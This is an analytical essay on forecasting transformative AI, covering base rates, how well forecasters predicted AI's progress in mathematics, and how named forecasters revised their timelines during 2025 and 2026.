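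Each estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. With no cases, the rule gives 50%. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 / (n + 1). For five cases, that is about 8% instead of 14%.

The cases also aren't independent. The decades after the Robbins proof and Deep Blue's victory overlap almost entirely, so the rule counts one uneventful decade almost twice.

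A more basic problem is that the calculation makes no use of the breakthroughs. If a forecaster ignores them and applies Laplace's rule to the 70 years since 1956, counting each year as a failure, the chance that transformative AI arrives in the next ten years is 10 / (70 + 10 + 1), or about 12%. That is close to the 14% based on breakthroughs. To learn whether a breakthrough makes transformative AI more likely, forecasters would have to compare decades that followed a breakthrough with decades that didn't. Transformative AI didn't arrive in either kind of decade, so they can't get the likelihood ratio they need from the historical record.

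### Whether general models belong in the same class

The main objection to this base rate is that most of the earlier systems could do only one thing. EQP handled only equations. Deep Blue could not have played checkers without a new program, so forecasters could have learned little from its victory about AI's ability to do other work, whether transformative AI was ten years away or a hundred. By contrast, the famous proofs of 2026 came mostly from general-purpose models. The objection therefore excludes the four-colour theorem, the Robbins conjecture, chess and protein structure from the reference class.

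The Logic Theorist is a stronger precedent than the other cases. The program was narrow, but Newell, Shaw and Simon believed its methods were general, and they soon built the General Problem Solver to show it. That program solved puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. By 1962, Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs remained at least partly unsolved. Go is a partial precedent, because a later version of AlphaGo's method also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi, though each trained network played only one game.

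In both cases, a method that worked on one well-defined problem also worked on others, which people could easily have mistaken for generality. Neither method by itself went on to handle unclear goals or missing information. The 2025 training experiments didn't test whether models could do this, so the rise in Remote Labor Index scores is better evidence that today's models are different.

With only two cases left, Laplace's rule gives 25% for ten years, and with only the Logic Theorist it gives 33%. These figures are higher only because there is less evidence to move them away from the rule's starting point of 50%, so they are no reason to expect transformative AI sooner. The objection therefore weakens the historical argument for a low forecast but doesn't support a high one.

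Burkhead's reservations about the Robbins proof are more useful than any of these rates because they concern specific differences that a forecaster can check. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in complex analysis, the field Burkhead used for contrast. AI models also write much of the code used to develop their successors, although people still direct the research. But people had posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and the unit-distance problem long before AI solved them, just as Robbins had posed his conjecture.

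## How well forecasters predicted AI's progress in mathematics

Several groups forecast AI's progress in mathematics, and most of them expected it to be slower than it was. These errors matter for timelines only if the same people also made similar errors about other things. Suppose someone in 2021 expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and transformative AI to arrive in 2060. If they underestimated AI in general, both dates are too late, but if they misjudged only how well mathematics suits AI, the 2060 forecast needs little change.

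### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also gave about 8% at the time, and its median date was 2039. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano accepted that he had lost the bet.

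The result is only weak evidence about which of them is the better forecaster. Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favors him by a likelihood ratio of 2. If AI had failed, the ratio would have favored Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano also pointed out that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

The most useful part of the bet for timelines is Christiano's advance statement of how he would react to losing. He said a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would move the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he considered gold twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. Since he gave gold an overall probability of 8%, those two probabilities were about 13% and 6%. To be consistent, he should have lowered his forecast from 25% to just under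 24% if no system had won gold by 2025.

He added that the update would be somewhat smaller if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is close to what happened, since both systems failed on the sixth problem in 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest was a poor test because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved before. With a slightly different set of problems, the same systems could have missed gold or won it without any new ability.

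Part of Christiano's original error was about mathematics rather than AI. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he recalled that he had first thought gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. Within a week, he raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, without seeing any new AI result. But AI did surprise him too. He wrote that AI's public progress in mathematics over the following four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

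### Forecasts of the MATH benchmark

MATH is a set of contest problems with short written answers. In August 2021, when the best AI score was 6.9%, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict future scores. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, almost as high as their forecast for 2025.

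Many experts would have predicted less accurately than the forecasters. Steinhardt had thought their forecast of 52% was surprisingly high. One of his doctoral students, Alexander Wei, predicted 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Wei later worked on OpenAI's Olympiad system and recalled his prediction when announcing its gold medal, in a post reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025).

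Nearly all of the jump in 2022 came from one model, Google's Minerva, which raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50%. Forecasters did much better after seeing Minerva. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored predictions he and the Metaculus crowd made in July 2022 for June 2023. The actual MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast (the 41st percentile of his distribution). The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did overall.

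Something similar happened in 2025 with FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems with automatically checkable answers. AI Digest, a publication that follows AI progress, asked 421 people at the start of the year to predict the best score at its end. The best score was 2% when the survey came out, but OpenAI's o3 model soon raised it to 24%, and the organisers updated the figure they gave respondents. The median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

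In both cases forecasters failed to foresee a jump and then extrapolated well from the new level, which limits how much their errors reveal. A forecaster who was surprised by Minerva and raised their forecast within weeks doesn't need to raise it again for the same error four years later. Only forecasters who kept underestimating progress in mathematics after correcting their forecasts have reason to suspect a deeper mistake.

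### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people in 2022 to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they assigned to the AI results that later occurred:

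| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters seem to have been slow to take account of Minerva. Steinhardt found that in the first stage of the tournament they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. AI passed that level by June 2023.

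It is tempting to count these as four separate failures. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of

0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000, that all of them would occur. But the same models produced all four results, and a general acceleration in language models would raise every score at once. If one such cause determined everything, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The true figure is somewhere between the two, probably much closer to 1 in 43. The tournament is therefore good evidence that superforecasters underestimated language models, but it provides only slightly more evidence than a single question would have.

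The superforecasters underestimated language models on many kinds of tests, including MMLU and QuALITY, which are not mainly tests of mathematics. They gave the MMLU result an even lower probability than the MATH result.

Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage, since many of the 38 questions scored so far concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, the result is disappointing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a report on an early survey of AI researchers, had suggested that AI progress might be regular enough for experts to predict, while acknowledging that political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation.

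### Millennium Prize problems

In 2023 Metaculus asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem before July 2025 (*Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 2023). The crowd's last forecast was 0.1%, and the question resolved to "No". Forecasters were right to expect no solution by then, but they misjudged how soon afterwards AI would solve one.

The largest set of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. In 2025 the institute asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. AI systems then helped to solve two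 of the problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, before the end of 2026.

The first two medians are close to what the record of human mathematicians would have suggested. People solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years after the list appeared in 2000, a rate of 0.04 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one solution between mid-2025 and the end of 2027 is

1 − e^(−0.04 × 2.5) ≈ 10%,

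and the chance by the end of 2030 is about 20%. The median expert's forecast was therefore no higher than one would get by assuming that mathematicians would carry on at their old pace, with AI's help whenever they succeeded. The panel may not have reasoned this way. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer mentions the one solved problem but says it isn't much to go on. Still, the comparison suggests that the median expert expected AI to speed up the solution of these problems only after 2030. By 2040 the human rate gives 46%, compared with the panel's 60%.

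The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of them weren't very surprised, so it would be misleading to say that "the experts" as a group were wrong.

Leading mathematicians also expected a longer wait. In interviews that Epoch AI published after introducing FrontierMath, Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at mathematical research in about ten years, and Terence Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years. The October 2026 manuscripts, most of which came from a single prompt, are strong evidence against Tao's forecast. Borcherds's forecast could still be right, because research also includes choosing questions and opening new fields.

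Whether a forecast was right can depend on small differences in how the question defines a solution. Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem, & Why Is Everyone Suddenly Talking* reports that mathematicians were debating whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result met the original prize criteria. This dispute matters much less for the panel's question, because substantial assistance also counts and the Riemann hypothesis is on the same list.

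Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has stricter conditions. The AI has to operate independently, and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof. The Riemann proof doesn't meet these conditions, because Alpöge guided Claude for months and released code without a paper. The 17 people who answered the question had a median date of December 2035. A forecaster could be badly wrong in answering "10% by 2027" to the panel's question and still turn out to be right in answering "2035" to this one.

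### How late experts placed mathematics

If experts expected AI to solve famous problems long before it could do most jobs, the proofs of 2026 would provide little evidence about the later stages of progress. They would suggest that AI was already much of the way to doing most jobs if experts expected the two milestones to come close together.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is stricter than most definitions of AGI, and it includes research mathematics. The median date in its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, was 2047. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*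 that this was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before.

A straight line between the panel's forecasts of 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040 reaches 50% in mid-2038. By this rough estimate, experts expected AI to help solve a Millennium problem about nine years before machines could outperform people at everything. Using the Metaculus median of December 2035 instead makes the gap about 11 years.

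By this estimate, AI would first assist with a famous mathematics problem fairly late, after more than half the time between 2025 and high-level machine intelligence had passed. It actually took about a year. If the nine-year gap between the two milestones still holds, high-level machine intelligence should arrive around 2035 instead of 2047. If the experts misjudged only mathematics, 2047 remains the best estimate and the gap is more than 20 years.

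The gap is very uncertain. The two forecasts come from different people in different years, and assisting with a proof is easier than producing one alone. The wording of the question matters at least as much. According to Sarma and colleagues, asking about the same level of AI in different ways can move the median forecast by 10 to 15 years, more than the estimated gap.

The survey's forecasts for tasks and occupations show an even larger discrepancy. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after the median for high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later milestone requires deployment as well as ability, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job, so the two questions are nearly the same. Researchers who answer them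 so differently probably don't have a precise date in mind for either, and an error of ten years about mathematics is small compared with a gap of 69.

### Whether the same forecasters misjudged other things

Comparing one group's forecasts in several areas is the best way to find out whether its error about mathematics was part of a broader error. The table gives median forecasts or probabilities, followed by the outcome. "Too slow" means the forecasters expected less change than occurred.

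| Forecasters | Mathematics | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH score in 2022: 12.7%, actually 50.3% (too slow) | MMLU: 57.1%, actually 67.5% (too slow)<br>Recognising actions in videos: 73.0%, actually 75.3% (slightly too slow)<br>Recognising images altered to fool AI: 70.4%, actually 66.6% (slightly too fast) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3%, happened (too slow) | Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024: $4.50 a kilogram, actually $7.50 (too fast)<br>Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024: 0.32 million tonnes, actually 0.01 million (too fast) |
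| AI Digest survey, for the end of 2025 | FrontierMath score: 40%, actually 40.7% (right) | Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld): 60%, actually 72.6% (too slow)<br>Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified): 88%, actually 80.9% (too fast)<br>Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: $16 billion, actually $30.4 billion (too slow)<br>Americans who call technology the country's most important problem: 2%, actually about 0.6% (too fast) |
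| Expert panel, 2025 | AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2027: 10%, happened (too slow) | Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench Pro): 33% by the end of 2030, reached soon after the survey closed (too slow)<br>Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030: 18% (not yet known) |

The groups that underestimated progress in mathematics usually underestimated it on other AI benchmarks too. In the programming result in the last row, for example, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model reached the score expected for 2030 about five years early. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made similar errors with much more recent information. Its January forecast of the time horizon on software tasks already looked too low by March. Its prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal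 that year also seemed to have failed by summer, though less clearly.

This pattern suggests that forecasters misjudged AI's progress in more than just mathematics. It doesn't show that they misjudged its progress on messy work, because nearly all these benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Both the general-improvement hypothesis and the checkability hypothesis predict surprisingly fast progress on such tests.

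The results outside benchmarks are mixed. The superforecasters expected too little from language models but too much from hydrogen and carbon capture, which require factories, equipment and falling costs, so scepticism about new technology alone doesn't explain their errors. Neither climate question involves AI, but transformative AI would also need a great deal of physical construction, so the errors are a reason not to assume that forecasters underestimate the pace of every kind of change. The climate experts' forecasts were even further off, but they can't be paired with the AI experts' forecasts because different people made them.

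**Revenue.** The AI companies' revenue is the only measure in the table of how much people will pay for AI. The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey was almost exactly right about mathematics but expected only about half the revenue the companies actually earned. If AI were advancing rapidly in mathematics but were much less useful than forecasters thought, one would expect revenue to have fallen short of their forecasts.

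Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for annualised revenue, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, so the old figure may explain around 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in the year.

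Revenue is still an imperfect measure of how well AI does messy work. Companies can earn it by selling programming help, which customers can test, or chatbots that people enjoy using. Firms may also pay for AI long before it changes their output. Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI finds that the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception.

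People who expected very fast progress made different errors. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. It had settled five of them by September 2026, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The settled forecasts were therefore right about mathematics but too optimistic about the pace of change in jobs and general ability.

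Five predictions chosen because they attracted attention can't establish a general pattern, and those that failed mostly got the date wrong. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed a wider range of forecasts covering the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had overestimated it only slightly. By his account, what company leaders predicted would happen in six months usually happened within six to 18 months. An error of up to a year matters little when deciding between 2035 and 2060 as the date for transformative AI.

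Most of the questions that would best separate the hypotheses resolve in 2030 or later. The expert panel's median forecast is that AI will assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, about four times the late-2024 level. The panel also expects AI to use 7% of US electricity and 15% of adults to use AI for companionship every day. The tournament includes 2030 questions on employment in rich countries and on the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. If the experts who gave AI a 10% chance of helping with a Millennium problem by 2027 also turn out to have guessed far too low on these 2030 questions, it will be much more plausible that a common error explains both underestimates.

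For one of the broader forecasts, the panel's experts estimated what share of the panel would later say that a "rapid" scenario best matched AI progress by 2030. The institute first reported their answer as a 23% chance that progress would follow that scenario. The share and the probability can differ, since a scenario might have a 40% chance of being the best match and still get only a few votes in most cases. The institute changed its wording after critics objected, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes.

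Until the later questions have answers, accuracy in predicting AI's progress in mathematics is a poor guide to whose timeline to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. In the tournament, short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to forecasts of long-term risk. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree mainly about how much can be learned from the benchmarks, and better predictions of AI's progress in mathematics can't settle that.

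## How forecasters changed their timelines during 2025 and 2026

Several forecasters published new timelines in 2025 and 2026 and explained why they had changed their minds. Most relied mainly on evidence about programming or AI research. Of the forecasters discussed here, only Dwarkesh Patel gave mathematics a leading role.

Each revision is like a medical case report about a patient who recovered after taking a drug. The recovery may be evidence that the drug works, but nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered without it.

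### The AI Futures Project

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group forecasts three levels of ability:

- **Automated Coder.** The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
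- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

Only the third level covers work outside AI companies, and even that isn't yet transformative AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, first moved his timeline later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that his median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates sharply because AI does the research, went from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. By the start of 2026 his median for the Automated Coder alone was late 2029. His timeline had therefore lengthened over a period in which AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. It then shortened again, as these medians for the Automated Coder show:

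| Forecaster | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10th to 90th percentile in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave mostly programming-related reasons for their shorter timelines. New models had kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. At his new rate, the lower requirement accounts for about six months (1.6 doublings)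 of a total shift of roughly a year and a half. The forecasters also cited the fast-growing revenue of coding agents and the short timelines of some researchers at AI companies. They listed no mathematical result, although GPT-5.2 Pro had proved a version of Erdős problem 728 in January.

**August.** The next update added two methods of forecasting the Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume in their simplest model that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the quantity doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

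5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months,

or until May 2028. The starting value matters a lot. A METR study had found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its method made them too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to May 2029.

Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs to each, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. It also says its dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

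The update appeared on 16 August, after the unit-distance result and OpenAI's first ten solutions to long-standing problems. The forecasters said their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

**November.** The third update was much larger, and appeared five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call that assessment the "single biggest source" of the change in their forecasts. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody substantially slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had the shortest timeline, and he gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group also puts the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

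They took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a chance of under 4% that the speed-up would be that large by November. They then ran the model with many different assumptions and kept only the runs that produced a speed-up of 1.7 in November. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because that implies slower growth between May and November. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

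This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it depends heavily on the figure of 1.7. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the total acceleration, including causes other than AI, had been only 1.3. Several of the simpler extrapolations also rely on Anthropic's data about its own staff and models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues thought the matter urgent, so they published before working out why their earlier model was wrong.

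None of the forecasting methods in their summary uses mathematical proofs as an input. Mathematics has some indirect influence, because the group measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes mathematical benchmarks.

### Other forecasters' revisions

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt | AI can do all AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% (January 2025) | 15% (August 2025) |
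| Ryan Greenblatt | The same by the start of 2033 | 50% (January 2025) | 45% (August 2025) |
| Rob Wiblin | AI can do all AI research | plausible in 2029 or 2030 (January 2026) | plausible in 2028 (July 2026) |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | – | median 2038 (July 2026) |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | most of a decade away (early 2026) | by 2030 (November 2026) |
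| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence | – | one in three within a year (November 2026) |
| Ege Erdil | AI can do all remote work; in 2026, full automation | about 2045 (2025) | median 2040 (November 2026) |

Ryan Greenblatt lengthened his timeline just after AI's success at the 2025 Olympiad. His reasons, given in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), were about software. He had thought AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, and he expected the doubling time to lengthen to 170 days.

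Greenblatt also gave only a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, because the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double every 96 days. METR's November 2026 estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months (about 110 days), much closer to the pace he thought unlikely than to the one he expected. His revision was reasonable given the evidence he had, but a year of faster progress in software undermined it.

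**Rob Wiblin**, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) that his timeline to AGI had become about a year shorter. He lists five reasons, including useful coding agents, AI companies' revenue and Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research. AI's continuing trouble with messy work was a reason for a longer timeline. In one trial, an AI agent ran a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and obtained an electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

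Wiblin considered the unit-distance result ambiguous, and it didn't change his forecast. He already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much computing power it had used on open problems to get this one result. He was also a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics by then. He was speaking on 3 July, before the Navier–Stokes proof and the October manuscripts.

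**Toby Ord** gave his median of 2038 in an interview with Wiblin (2026) recorded a day earlier. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that makes science and technology advance twice as fast. This definition is demanding, and he also expects delays after AI becomes extremely intelligent. He compares such a system to a brilliant new graduate who lacks the experience to run Apple. AI might need from six months to 20 years to gain the necessary experience, depending on the job. Ord thinks the best single summary of the evidence on timing is "We don't know", and he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

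He considered the unit-distance proof impressive. But he pointed out that when calculators took over much of mathematicians' work, nobody saw it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near.

**Dwarkesh Patel** had doubted that AI could soon replace office workers. In June 2025, in a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he gave even odds that AI could do a small firm's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, and they didn't improve with feedback as his human editors did.

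In his November essay, Patel calls the explosive growth in AI's mathematical ability "a really important update" and treats it as a preview of what will happen to AI research. He also cites METR's assessment, but his interest in mathematics came first. The introduction to Patel's interview shows that by mid-September he was already discussing with Noam Brown what progress in mathematics implied for automated AI research. This makes it more credible that mathematics influenced his forecast and wasn't just an illustration he added later.

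**Paul Christiano** wrote in March 2026 (quoted by Wiblin) that AI progress was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2021. He added that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends, and that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon. In November he told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. Mowshowitz (*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026) quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry was the increasing automation of AI development. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

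### Why Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a reason to discount mathematics in a 2025 interview with Patel, before any of the famous proofs. He argued that many of AI's milestones since 1950, such as chess and Go, had involved complex reasoning, so its skill at such reasoning was less surprising than it looked. He thought AI would take much longer to become good at acting in unfamiliar situations. For example, he said no AI could play a newly released video game from start to finish, though most such games aren't hard for people.

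His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu added a rough count. AI had gained a major new ability about once every three years, while developers increased the computing used in training by a factor of about a billion or more. Besiroglu thought it could grow by a further factor of only a thousand to ten thousand before the cost took up a sizeable share of world output. If AI still lacked several major abilities, full automation would take decades.

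Erdil and Kokotajlo debated their timelines in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November. They disagree mainly about a software-only singularity, in which AI systems find ways to get much more out of a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. The improved systems find further gains, and the cycle continues long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months.

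Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to make it likely. He puts the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years, which Patel summarises as about 20% before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He thinks AI will probably take over the whole research process in 2027, and that the resulting acceleration will quickly remove the current weaknesses that Erdil's longer timeline depends on, such as the enormous amount of data models need to learn something.

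Both accept that their disagreement is smaller than their reputations suggest. Their odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 1, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring Erdil to 50%. Mathematics is unlikely to provide that evidence, because Erdil's main doubt was about how far a feedback loop in AI research could go, and Alpöge had already released the Riemann proof a week before they published the debate.

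Erdil has become more optimistic about the abilities he once stressed. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If that happens, he shouldn't shorten his timeline much, because his median of 2040 already reflects the prediction. If the prediction fails, he would have reason to lengthen it.

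### Public forecasts

Since 2020, Metaculus has asked when a developer will announce the first general AI system, in a question titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The figures below come from that question in December 2024, February 2025 and July 2026, and from copies kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

| Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 |
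| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 |

The median forecast moved three years later between February 2025 and February 2026, even though AI reached Olympiad gold in between. The Olympiad result may have moved it earlier for a while, but if so, other developments outweighed that effect. The median then moved about two and a half years earlier by July 2026. Seven months of that shift came within 17 days in late February and March, when enthusiasm about coding agents was high and the unit-distance result was still two months away. The July forecast predates the Navier–Stokes proof, so it doesn't reflect forecasters' reactions to that result.

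These shifts are small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In February 2025, the middle half of the crowd's distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038. The number of forecasters grew from about 1,400 to 1,800 over the whole period, so new participants may account for some of the shifts.

### Three uses of mathematics

Forecasters can use AI's success in mathematics as direct evidence of general ability, as a preview of AI research, or as confirmation of a trend they already expected.

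None of the forecasters here relies mainly on the direct argument. Wiblin considers it, since an original theorem might show that AI can produce new ideas, but he would want to see models suddenly rethink a whole problem. He argues that developers don't directly reward such insights, so their appearance would suggest a deeper understanding that might carry over to other subjects. But training on mathematics rewards these insights indirectly when they lead to correct proofs, so it could produce insight that works only in mathematics.

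Patel treats mathematics as a preview of AI research. A forecaster who doubts that the two are alike, or that faster research would make AI good at messy work, should revise their timelines less than Patel did.

AI's proofs mostly confirm what Wiblin expected, which is a good reason not to change a forecast. That reason doesn't apply to people who were surprised by the proofs.

The blog Planned Obsolescence expressed surprise at AI's progress but revised its forecasts cautiously. In August it scored ten predictions about 2026, two in each of five areas. AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics, a bit ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in logistics and video. For example, AI could probably produce a simple visual novel but was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. The blog didn't treat these results as an automatic reason to raise the probability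 of an intelligence explosion, partly because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. The uneven scores support that caution, since a general acceleration should have put logistics ahead of schedule too.

### Simultaneous evidence and shared opinions

The three most dramatic revisions, by the AI Futures Project, Patel and Christiano, appeared between 10 and 16 November. In the preceding ten weeks, OpenAI had published the Navier–Stokes proof and its 722 manuscripts, METR had reported on Anthropic, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Readers can't tell from the final forecasts alone how much each event contributed. If a forecaster's odds rose sixfold, for example, METR's report could have doubled them and mathematics tripled them, or the other way round. Only the Riemann proof is easy to rule out as a cause, because Alpöge released it later, on 20 November.

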